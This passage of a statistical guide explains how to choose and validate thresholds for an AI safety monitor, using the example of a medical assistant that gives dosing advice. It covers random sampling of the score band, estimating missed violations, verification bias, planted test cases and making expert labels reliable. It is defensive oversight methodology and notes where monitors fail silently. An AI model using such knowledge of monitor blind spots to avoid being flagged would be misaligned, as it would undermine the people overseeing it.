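The sample has to be drawn at random from the band. If the experts labeled the 200 highest-scoring cases below 0.9, they would probably find a larger share of violations than the band as a whole contains.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend AI agents), shows how much a small sample of this kind can reveal. The study's count of vulnerable skills left out those its classifier scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Reviewers then read 50 of these skills. Of the 50, 22 were vulnerable (44%), 19 were harmless, and experts disagreed on the other nine. Even if all nine were harmless, the confidence interval for the vulnerable share starts at 30%, so flagging this band is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed vulnerability is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false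 positive.

### How many labels it takes to rule out misses

Estimating how many violations the monitor misses is much harder, because most conversations score below 0.6 and few of those contain violations. If p is the share of these low-scoring conversations that contain a violation, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n after n labels without a violation.

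| Low-scoring conversations labelled, no violation found | Expert hours | Upper limit on the share | Upper limit on weekly misses among 98,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 | 5% | 4,900 |
| 100 | 17 | 3% | 2,940 |
| 300 | 50 | 1% | 980 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.3% | 294 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 98 |

If an operator reads 300 low-scoring conversations and finds no violations, the monitor could still be missing 980 a week. In World B, where 500 violations score below 0.6, a sample of 300 contains none of them 22% of the time. In World A, only ten violations score that low, so experts would have to read about 9,800 conversations to expect to find one.

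The same rule helps the operator within the band, where finding no violations in 62 labelled cases is enough to put the upper limit on the violation rate below 4.8%.

As with the Parkinson's chatbot, a low share of violations among unflagged cases can still mean many misses. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, ran 97 classifiers on Reddit comments and flagged a comment if at least 80 of them objected to it. One of the researchers then labelled random comments from four ranges:

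| Classifiers that objected | Comments labelled | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fewer than 80 | 400 | 1% |
| 80 to 84 | 200 | 9.5% |
| 85 to 89 | 200 | 12% |
| 90 or more | 200 | 28% |

With a cost ratio of 20, these figures support a threshold of 80, since only the bottom range is below 4.8%. A lower threshold might be better, because the comments just below 80 could contain more violations than the rest of that range. The 1% is the share of unflagged comments that were violations, although Park and colleagues describe it as a near-zero false-negative rate. In their worked example, a forum about videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of comments, and about a fifth of those were violations, or 5% of all comments. One percent of the other 75% is another 0.75%, so the classifiers missed about 13% of the violations. This estimate is rough, because the 1% comes from four comments.

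### Verification bias

Many teams label only the cases their monitor flags, because reviewers read those anyway. As with the wellness chatbot's ten alerts, a team can use these labels to measure precision but not sensitivity, because they include no violations that the monitor missed. If the medical operator calculated the strict threshold's sensitivity from such labels alone, it would get 100% in both worlds, when the true figures are 89% in World A and 20% in World B. Medical researchers call this error verification bias.

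Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested a system that raises an alert when doctors treat a patient in an unusual way, for example by not continuing a drug that similar patients receive. They used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients from 2002 to 2006. The system produced 4,870 candidate alerts, and 15 doctors, in groups of three, reviewed 222 of them. At least two of the three doctors considered the alert useful in 55% of cases. This share was 25% for the alerts with the lowest scores and 66% for those with the highest.

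In choosing the 222 alerts, Hauskrecht and colleagues deliberately included more with high scores, so 55% is probably higher than the rate among all 4,870. They also preferred patients with several alerts, to save reading time, and acknowledge that such patients may be more complicated cases. The candidates were only the most unusual decisions about each drug or test. Nobody reviewed decisions that the system classified as normal, so the study doesn't show how many treatment errors the system missed.

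The share of useful alerts in each score range is more informative than the overall average. If a quarter of even the lowest-scoring alerts are useful, anyone who thinks a missed error is more than three times as bad as a needless alert should keep those alerts and ask experts to look at cases that score just below them.

FINRA's *Thresholding User Guide*, which documents software from the US brokerage industry's regulator, describes the same problem in live monitoring. Investigators learn whether an alert was justified only if they look into it, so cases below the threshold are never labelled. The developers found no good way to correct for this bias afterwards. Instead, their software uses the best threshold so far most of the time, but at intervals it requests a label for the next case, whatever its score. It calculates the threshold only from these unbiased labels. It explores again once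 the estimated benefit of the last exploration, added up over the rounds since, outweighs the burden of another one. In the guide's example, the probability of exploring falls from about 45% at the start to about 5% after 3,600 rounds.

This works best when violations are common. In World A, only one conversation in 444 is a violation, so labelling conversations as they arrive would mostly yield harmless examples. The medical operator would learn more by exploring only within the band.

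### Weighting a sample that is not uniform

Experts can label a larger share of cases in some score ranges than in others and still get unbiased totals, provided that every case had a known chance of selection above zero. Each labelled case is then weighted by one divided by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If experts label 200 of the 1,500 conversations in the band, each one counts as 7.5 conversations.

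In World B, a sample of 600 conversations might look like this:

| Score | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 500 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.6 up to 0.9 | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | 40 | 300 |
| below 0.6 | 98,000 | 300 | 327 | 1 | 327 |

Without weights, the loose threshold seems to catch 80 of 81 violations, or 99%. With weights, the estimate is 500 of 827, or 60%, much closer to the true 50%. But this estimate depends heavily on the last row. It would be 43% if the experts had found two violations there and 100% if they had found none. Weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't make up for having too few labels where violations are rare.

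How to divide the labels therefore depends on the question. To rank the two thresholds, all the labels should go to the band. To estimate the total number of violations in World B as precisely as possible, about 89% should go to conversations below 0.6. The ideal division for this estimate is proportional to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, but nobody knows that standard deviation in advance. Dividing labels in proportion to group size alone would leave only nine of 600 for the band, far too few to choose a threshold.

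*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looked for people whose photographs appear in both the training and the test data of face recognition systems. Reviewers checked ten flagged people in each of six similarity ranges, then 20 more in each of the two ranges closest to the threshold. Extra labels were most useful there because precision was expected to be lowest. The study estimated overall precision by averaging the confirmed shares from the six ranges, weighted by the number of flags in each. Because the sample contained only flagged people, it cannot be used to measure misses.

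Sampling by score also makes estimates steadier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this for a language model that classifies records of a central bank's conversations with firms. In 1,000 simulated draws, switching from random sampling to taking 60 texts from each of ten score ranges reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread of the precision estimate fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

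A more complex method also varies the chance of selection within each range, so that experts see more of the cases on which the classifier seems likely to be wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested how well it estimates a classifier's overall error rate on six datasets. Random sampling's average squared error was about nine times as large as the method's with 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times as large with 500 labels on credit defaults. On another set of digits, dropping the ranges and varying only the chance of selection worked better.

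This method is risky when the monitor is confidently wrong. If the monitor gives a violation a very low score, the method may give it a tiny chance of selection and therefore an enormous weight if an expert does see it. The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove conditions under which their method is more precise than the simpler ones, but the operator can't check those conditions without labels they don't have yet. A plain random sample is good enough for 200 conversations from a single band.

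### Fixing the selection rule in advance

Before anyone reads a conversation, the operator should write down the rule for choosing a threshold from the labels, the cost ratio, and how to count conversations that experts cannot decide. An operator who sees the labels first can find a reason for almost any threshold. For the medical assistant, the rule could be to use the strict threshold if at most three of the 200 conversations are violations and the loose one if at least 17 are. Otherwise, experts would label another 200, and the operator would use the loose threshold if at least 20 of the 400 are violations.

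Xin (2026) followed such a plan in *What Should We Remove?*, a study of leaked test questions. Developers train language models on large collections of mathematics problems, some of which are copies of questions in the tests they later use to measure the models. A program can remove any training problem whose similarity to a test question is above a threshold.

The study covered 16 collections with almost 1.7 million problems. An existing search had found 21,796 suspicious pairs, each made up of a training problem and a test question. Xin grouped these by collection, test, the verdicts of existing detection rules and five ranges of similarity, and drew up to two pairs from each group. Two reviewers labelled the resulting 594 pairs, and the estimates used inverse-probability weights. Before the labelling began, Xin fixed five candidate thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98 and decided to choose the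 lowest one with a precision of at least 90% on 448 of the pairs, counting undecided pairs as false positives. Xin kept the other 146 pairs, which came from different test questions, to check the choice.

No threshold came close to meeting Xin's fixed rule. The best had a precision of 21%, so Xin selected none. On the other 146 pairs, a threshold of 0.95 had a precision of 78% by the same strict count, and someone without a fixed rule might have reported it as the best.

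The target was out of reach because every candidate removed a problem if its similarity was above the threshold or if it shared enough wording with a test question. The wording rule alone produced an estimated 285 false positives, compared with only about 235 real leaks in total. Raising the similarity threshold could not remove any of those false positives.

Overall precision was also the wrong quantity for choosing a threshold, for the reason given earlier: what matters is the share of real leaks among the pairs that each lower threshold adds. The published rates imply these shares, leaving out undecided pairs:

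| Similarity range added | Real leaks, 448 pairs | Real leaks, other 146 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 up to 0.98 | 21% | 97% |
| 0.90 up to 0.95 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.85 up to 0.90 | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.80 up to 0.85 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Someone who considers a missed leak 20 times as bad as removing a good problem would choose 0.90 on both sets of pairs, although 4.6% and 4.3% are too close to the cut-off to be sure with so few labels. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad would choose 0.95 on the smaller set and none of these ranges on the larger. Fixing a rule in advance prevents cherry-picking, but the rule should weigh how bad each error is rather than require a round number for precision.

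Xin notes that the estimates of misses cover only pairs the original search found, so they exclude any leak the search overlooked. The search admitted only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80, so it is unsurprising that a threshold of 0.80 caught 99 to 100% of the known leaks. This is also verification bias, but it enters one step earlier, during the search.

Xin checked whole problems as well as pairs, because removing a problem with one false match may still be right if another match is real. Reviewers labelled every suspicious match of 80 problems. A threshold of 0.80 would remove 59 of these problems, but 52 of the 59 had no real leak among their matches. The medical operator should likewise have experts read the whole conversation, since a flag on a harmless message can be correct if another message contains dangerous advice.

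### What ten labels can do

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few labels improve a threshold. The study tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with a probability, on 44 benchmarks for failures such as deception and privacy violations. With a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. Fitting the threshold on ten labelled cases raised the median to 0.793, close to the 0.822 achieved by fitting it on half of each benchmark.

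Most of this gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had checked against human judgement or a known answer, especially four where Jev ranked the cases well but gave them all low scores. On benchmarks with validated labels, the ten-label threshold lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels can correct a badly wrong threshold, but they may add more noise than information to one that is already reasonable.

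No method without labels did as well. Guo and colleagues tried a standard correction that estimates the base rate from the scores, and it reduced F1 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when averaged over all benchmarks, but on a typical benchmark its average probability differed from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. A monitor that its supplier correctly describes as calibrated overall may therefore be poorly calibrated for a single rule, such as the one about dosing advice.

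Ten labels are too few to show whether the violation rate in the medical assistant's band is above or below 4.8%. In World A, ten random conversations from the band usually contain no violations, which gives an interval for the rate with an upper limit of 26%. In World B, they contain two on average, and finding two gives an interval that starts at 2.5%, so both intervals include 4.8%.

Even with many labels, a chosen threshold can do worse than the default if the labels come from a different source than the cases being flagged. Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, used Jev and two other models to find risky or wasteful settings in files that automate software builds. They had 1,710 labels. Choosing Jev's threshold on some projects and testing it on others from the same benchmark raised its F1 from 79.7% to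 85.4%. But when they applied thresholds chosen on the whole benchmark to 46 files from an older study, all three models did worse than with the default of 0.5. Jev's F1 fell from 76.4% to about 73%.

The benchmark differed from those files in ways that affect the choice of threshold. Half of its cases were positive, compared with 31.5% in the older study. It also included only cases where human annotators had confirmed an existing detector's verdict, so it left out disputed cases. Gheyi and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds on newly labelled files representative of those the tool will check.

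### Choosing cases when the budget is tiny

If an expert will label only a few cases, a program can try to pick the most informative ones. Correia and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in the car powertrain simulations described earlier. The expert labelled one, five or ten recordings in each of five rounds over 28 days, and the labels accumulated. At the end, the average F1 was:

| Recordings chosen | 1 per round | 5 per round | 10 per round |
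| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Highest scores | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Closest to the current threshold | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Most unlike those already labelled | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The threshold set without labels scored 0.04, and the best possible threshold scored 0.68. Choosing varied cases helped most when there were very few labels, while choosing at random was best with ten per round. With one label per round, choosing at random or near the threshold was at first worse than using no labels. Many of the differences are within the noise, since the standard deviations go up to 0.25.

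Choosing cases near the threshold probably did so badly because the method began with an arbitrary threshold, the average score, and kept selecting cases around it. Sampling the band is a similar idea, but the medical operator already has two sensible candidate thresholds and samples the whole range between them.

Deliberately selecting cases can help the operator find a promising threshold, but not measure how good it is. When a program picks a case because it is unusual, the operator doesn't know the probability of its selection and so cannot weight it. For the medical assistant, the operator could use such cases to find a third candidate, say 0.75, but should then compare it with the neighbouring candidates on random samples from the bands between them.

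### Planted violations

An operator can create test violations instead of searching for rare real ones. Experts write conversations that contain dangerous dosing advice, so they already know the correct label for each one. They then run the conversations through the monitor and count how many it flags.

In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026), Luvini, Longo and colleagues tested a monitor that compares radio traffic between controllers and pilots with the movements of the aircraft and reports broken rules, such as when a pilot does not repeat an instruction within 30 seconds. They altered 255 real events, by deleting a pilot's reply or letting a deadline pass by half a second, to create 1,495 situations, 831 of them violations. The monitor classified every situation correctly.

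They also annotated three hours of real traffic in full, without seeing the monitor's output. The monitor found 11 of the 12 violations in this traffic and raised three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.85.

If the 831 planted violations were a random sample of real ones, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.4%. For the 12 violations in the real recordings, the estimate is about 8%, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 38%. The planted cases tested the rules inside the monitor, while real traffic also tests the speech recognition and the language model that turns words into instructions, where much can go wrong. With other language models or settings, the same rules found only four to eight of the 12 violations. Luvini and colleagues compared five configurations on these 12 violations and reported the best result, so that configuration's true performance is probably somewhat lower.

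Planted cases are still valuable because a miss proves that the monitor has a defect, and the operator can repeat the same test after every update. They also cover violations that are too rare to appear in any sample small enough for experts to label. Three hours of ordinary air traffic contained no accident, so Luvini and colleagues reconstructed two from the official reports. In the reconstruction of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the monitor flagged a pilot 31 seconds before impact for descending against an order from the collision warning system.

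But planted cases are not enough to choose a threshold. Suppose experts write 100 dangerous replies for the medical assistant, and the monitor scores 60 of them at 0.9 or more, 35 between 0.6 and 0.9, and five lower. Even if real violations follow the same pattern, the 0.6–0.9 band contains at least 72 of them a week only if there are more than about 205 a week in total, and the test does not measure that total. Real violations may also look different, because people who write examples of bad advice tend to make them obvious, while a real violation can be a single wrong number in an otherwise careful answer.

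### When to draw a new sample

Labels describe particular conversations under a particular rule, and the band depends on the monitor's scores. What the operator can reuse depends on which of these has changed:

| What changed | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The cost ratio | Keep the labels and compare the band's share with the new cut-off |
| The candidate thresholds | Sample the scores that the old band did not cover |
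| The monitor, its prompt or its version | Rescore the conversations and sample the new band |
| The assistant, its users or what they ask about | Draw a new random sample |
| The rule itself | Have experts read the old sample again under the new rule |

After the monitor changes, the old labels remain correct, but they come only from conversations that the old monitor scored between 0.6 and 0.9. The new band also contains conversations that could not have been selected for labeling before, and the share of violations among them could be quite different.

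A monitor can change without its operator noticing. Gheyi and colleagues ran one OpenAI model three times on the same files and got identical scores. After edits that should not matter, 54 of 1,710 verdicts changed, and adding a neutral comment raised one score from 0.03 to 0.76. They could not rule out that OpenAI had updated the model in the 26 hours between the runs. An operator who rents a monitor should therefore keep a fixed set of old conversations and rescore it regularly.

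Changes in the conversations are harder to detect, since World A could turn into World B without any change in the number of flags. To catch this, experts can label 20 random conversations from the band every week and draw a full sample of 200 if they find three or more violations. While 1% of the band are violations, a weekly sample will contain three or more about once in 1,000 weeks. If the share rises to 20%, the first weekly sample has a 79% chance of containing that many.

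## Making expert labels reliable enough to judge a threshold

The sampling plan for the medical assistant treats every expert label as correct. But experts make mistakes, and when violations are rare, a few mistakes can lead the operator to choose the wrong threshold.

### How small label errors reverse the choice

Suppose an expert is only as accurate as the model judge in the earlier example, recognising 90% of violations and 95% of harmless conversations. In World A's band, the expert would find 13 or 14 of the 15 violations but also mislabel about 74 harmless conversations. The band would then seem to contain 88 violations, or 5.9% of its conversations. This is above the 4.8% cut-off, so the operator would wrongly choose the loose threshold. An operator who used this expert with the sampling plan from the previous section would choose the wrong threshold about 80% of the time.

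The expert's false positives cause almost all the damage. In World A, the choice is wrong on average if the expert labels more than about one in 26 harmless conversations as violations. The risk is much lower in World B, where an expert with no false positives would have to miss more than three quarters of the violations before the strict threshold looked better.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for this, but it makes the estimate less certain. With 200 labels, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval in World A no longer excludes the cut-off. The operator also has to know the expert's error rates. An operator can measure a model judge's error rates against expert labels, but usually has no better authority to measure the experts against.

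Preventing errors is therefore better than correcting for them. If three such experts label each conversation and err independently, their majority vote makes World A's band appear to contain 1.7% violations, well below the cut-off. But if all three mistake the same leaflet quotations for advice, the majority label will also be wrong.

### A labelling protocol

The experts need to know the field the rule covers. For the medical assistant, they would be clinical pharmacists or doctors who adjust doses themselves, and preferably not people who built the assistant or the monitor.

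They also need a written definition of a violation, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be suicidal. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk, instead of a question about whether the response was safe. For the medical assistant, the definition could be: "The reply tells this patient to take more, less or none of a prescribed medicine, without telling them to ask a clinician first." It should exclude quoting a leaflet and make clear whether "skip tonight's tablet and ring the doctor in the morning" counts.

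Experts should see the whole conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, these two problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller context would not eliminate it.

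The operator should hide the monitor's score and flag from the experts, because an expert who sees a score of 0.88 will look harder for a violation. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, the experts saw the instruction, the history and the screenshot, but not the name of the model, the automated scores or each other's answers. If every conversation comes from the band, experts may still work out that all of them are suspicious, so the operator can mix in some conversations from above and below the band and leave these out of the estimate.

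Each expert should label alone and be able to answer "uncertain". *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's ratings of counselling dialogues with human ones and dropped cases that an annotator had marked neutral, leaving 86 of 100 for the comparison with the human consensus. The dropped cases are probably the hardest, so excluding them makes the agreement look better. It is safer to keep uncertain cases and calculate the result twice, counting them once as violations and once as harmless.

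### Settling disagreements without favouring a threshold

When experts disagree, an adjudicator has to decide the final label. The original votes should stay on file, because the final label doesn't show whether the case was obvious or divided the experts. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow a request, warn, send it for review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a separate model gave a different label. Including those 932 cases is sensible, because two people can make the same mistake.

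But the monitor under test must not determine which cases get a second look. Suppose one expert with the error rates above labels World A's whole band, and a second expert, with the same error rates, rereads only the labels that conflict with a threshold and has the final say:

| Labels reread | Number reread | Violations after rereading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| those that conflict with the loose threshold | 1,412 | 160 |
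| those that conflict with the strict threshold | 88 | 16 |

The loose threshold flags the whole band, so it conflicts only with "harmless" labels, and rereading those can only add violations. Rereading the labels that conflict with the strict threshold can only remove violations. Rereading only one threshold's conflicts therefore favors that threshold. Medical researchers call this selective rereading discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues expected it to do best in some scenarios, but they report that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating a test's sensitivity and specificity.

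### Was it a violation, or was a warning worthwhile?

If the operator applies a cost ratio afterwards, the form should ask experts whether each conversation is a violation, not whether a warning would be worthwhile. At a cost ratio of 20, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 4.8%. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 conversations in the band each have a 10% chance of being a violation, and the rest are clearly harmless. An expert asked about warnings would call 300 of them worthwhile, or 20% of the band, although only about 30 conversations (2%) are violations. An operator who compared that 20% with the 4.8% cut-off would apply the cost ratio twice and wrongly choose the loose threshold.

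The labels in *Guarding with Judgment* are of the second kind, since "warn" and "review" are actions. Hauskrecht and colleagues also collected labels of this kind when they asked doctors whether patient-monitoring alerts were useful. Such labels can show whether reviewers find the flags helpful, but they don't measure the share of violations.

People also seem to agree less about importance than about facts. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge human and AI reviewers' criticisms of 82 papers. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Part of the gap arises because the question about significance had three possible answers instead of two.

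### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two experts give the same label. It can be high by chance, since two people who call nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two experts would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

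Kappa can be lower when one label is rare, even if experts agree just as often. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two rheumatologists who compare 46 pairs of X-rays for joint damage. In both examples, the doctors agree on 38 pairs, or 83%. But kappa is 0.63 when they see damage progressing in 37% of pairs and only 0.45 when they see it in 80%, because chance agreement is higher when most pairs get the same label.

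The effect is larger for the medical assistant. Here are the expected results if two experts with the error rates above label the whole band and err independently:

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say violation | 16 | 246 |
| Only one says violation | 144 | 168 |
| Neither says violation | 1,340 | 1,086 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
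| Positive agreement | 18% | 75% |

The experts are equally skilled in both worlds, but anyone judging them by kappa would think they were much worse in World A. In such cases, researchers often switch to Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare labels. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did so because kappa for their correctness question was only 0.28, while AC1 was 0.82. They call the AC1 value almost perfect, but that description comes from a scale made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

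For choosing a threshold, AC1 is more misleading than kappa. It is 0.89 in World A, even though a single expert's labels lead to the wrong choice there. Kappa is a poor measure of the experts' skill, but its low value correctly indicates that one expert's "violation" labels are unreliable here, since only 15% of them are right.

De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative agreement separately. Positive agreement is the probability that, if one expert calls a conversation a violation, the other does too. It equals 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of cases that both experts call violations and d is the number on which they disagree. In World A it is 18%, so an operator should not rely on a single expert. Reporting the full table of counts is better still, because readers can calculate any measure from it.

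### How well experts agree about AI outputs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures, and their measures aren't directly comparable:

| Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bentley and colleagues | six clinicians, three for each of 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk | alpha 0.77; all three agreed on 75% of ratings |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | two product specialists, 158 representative outputs of phone agents | 85% raw; kappa 0.75 |
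| OpenAI | psychiatrists and psychologists, more than 1,800 responses on mental health | 71 to 77% raw |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two for each of 29,511 cases | all agreed on 77.5% of cases |

Experts will probably agree less on conversations in the medical assistant's band than on ordinary ones, because the band contains cases that the monitor scores as suspicious but not flagrant. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately used prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified, and its annotators reached a kappa of only 0.55.

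The lowest figures come from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD.

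Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies that averaging could not reconcile. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The interviews support this conclusion, but the scale with the worst agreement, which rated whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, also suggests a simpler cause of disagreement. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2 on that scale, and explained that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. A written rule like the one in the form Bentley and colleagues used could have settled whether such a reminder was necessary.

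That may partly explain why Bentley's clinicians agreed so much more on an equally difficult subject. They also answered more specific questions, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations. However, all six worked for the company that developed the evaluation, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. A team from one employer may agree partly because its members share habits that other clinicians don't. Specific questions also didn't remove every serious disagreement. The most common disagreement between two of Bentley's clinicians was that one saw best practice and the other a high potential for harm.

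### CleanPatrick: a threshold that depends on three experts

In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) used a small expert panel, much as the medical operator would, to set thresholds for flagging faults in 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. They had 933 medical crowd workers vote on whether images were off-topic, near-duplicates or labelled with a clearly wrong diagnosis, and used a statistical model to turn the votes into a probability for each case. Three dermatologists then judged 400 cases for each kind of fault, 20 from each of 20 ranges of probability. The researchers put the threshold where the share of cases that the dermatologists confirmed as faults began to rise.

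They used a bootstrap to see how much the thresholds depended on these particular experts. They drew three experts from the panel, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the threshold, repeating this 1,000 times.

| Fault | Krippendorff's alpha | Threshold | 95% interval from the bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-duplicate | 0.91 | 0.72 | no change |
| Off-topic | 0.60 | 0.76 | no change |
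| Wrong diagnosis | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.77 |

For wrong diagnoses, the number of images above the threshold ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500. Reporting this range is good practice, and few studies do it. But a bootstrap over three people is less informative than one might expect from 1,000 repetitions. In seven out of nine draws, at least one expert appears twice and decides the "majority" alone. The procedure therefore compares only four sets of labels, each dermatologist's own and the majority vote of all three, and cannot show what a fourth dermatologist would have said.

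The rule for placing the threshold also ignores how harmful each kind of mistake is. A majority of the dermatologists called only 33 of the 400 diagnoses clearly wrong. At least 80 of the 400 must have been above the threshold, because the sample covered the whole range of probabilities evenly. So the experts confirmed an error in at most about 40% of the sampled cases above it. This may be fine for someone who wants to find as many wrong diagnoses as possible, but not for someone who would delete the flagged images without looking at them.

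### When experts keep disagreeing

Some disagreements disappear once the experts compare reasons, for example because one of them overlooked a message. Others remain because the conversation lacks a necessary fact, such as the prescribed dose, so there is a correct answer but nobody can tell what it is from the text. If the experts agree on every fact and still differ about whether the reply breaks the rule, the conversation has no single ground truth until someone makes the rule more precise.

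Suppose three pharmacists have labelled 400 conversations from the band and compared their reasons. Two of them find the same 12 violations. The third finds 40, which are those 12 plus 28 replies that tell a patient to skip one tablet and call the doctor in the morning. If a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false warning, the loose threshold is better when at least 20 of the 400 conversations are violations.

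A majority vote gives 12 violations and supports the strict threshold. Majority voting is reasonable when experts make scattered mistakes, but here it conceals a two-to-one disagreement about policy, and a different panel might have voted the other way. When each expert's labels are analysed separately, two experts' labels support the strict threshold and the third's support the loose one. If all three had supported the same threshold, the operator could have used it without resolving the experts' disagreements about individual conversations.

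Since they don't, the operator has to decide whether the rule covers skipping one tablet. Whoever is responsible for patient safety should make this decision, not the pharmacist with the casting vote, because it determines what the assistant may do. The experts then reread all 400 conversations to check this point, including those they had agreed on.

A clearer rule can make experts agree on something that matters less, such as whether a reply contains a number. In Han and Kim's experiment, a rewritten grading guide made model judges agree more with each other but not with human experts. The operator should also check whether some experts are stricter than others overall. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and another marked 103 from the same set. A difference of that size could turn an estimate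 of 3.5% into 5.5% and reverse the choice of threshold.

### A complete study for the medical assistant

The study needs three clinical pharmacists to label the conversations, a fourth to check some of their work, and a coordinator to draw the sample, remove names and keep the scores hidden. Before anyone reads a conversation, the operator writes down the definition of a violation, the cost ratio of 20, the lowest and highest ratios that the people affected gave, and the decision rule.

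Each pharmacist labels 240 conversations. Of these, 200 are a random sample from the band, ten score at least 0.9, and ten score below 0.6. A clinician outside the panel wrote the other 20, half with dangerous advice and half with harmless replies that resemble it. The written cases show when a pharmacist has misunderstood the definition, but there are too few of them to measure error rates.

| Step | Conversations | Experts | Total hours |
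| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice and discussion | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| Independent labels | 240 | 3 | 120 |
| Second reading of disputed or uncertain cases | about 50 | 3 | 25 |
| Check of cases on which all three agreed | 40 | 1 | 7 |
| All | | | 167 |

The hours are based on an assumed ten minutes per conversation. The scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues needed about seven minutes for each criticism. The estimate of 50 disputed cases holds if the pharmacists agree unanimously about as often as Bentley's clinicians did.

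In the second reading, each pharmacist sees the others' reasons without their names and then gives a final label. The original label stays in the records. This step removes most slips, so most remaining disagreements are about the rule. The fourth pharmacist, who did not attend the practice session, labels 40 conversations on which the other three agreed, including up to 20 they called violations and the rest harmless. If this pharmacist rejects more than a few of the agreed violations, the other three probably misread the definition in the same way, and the operator should revise it and have the sample relabelled before using it.

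For the main analysis, the operator counts the violations among the 200 band conversations by majority of the final labels, treating "uncertain" as harmless. The operator then applies the previous section's decision rule, choosing the strict threshold if there are at most three violations and the loose one if there are at least 17. If the count falls in between, the panel labels the second batch of 200, which takes about 132 more hours. The operator then repeats the analysis with each pharmacist's final labels, with uncertain cases counted as violations, and with the lowest and highest cost ratios. If the choice changes with the pharmacist or the treatment of uncertain cases, the operator clarifies the rule as described above. If it changes only with the cost ratio, more labels of the same conversations won't help, and someone has to decide whose ratio to use.

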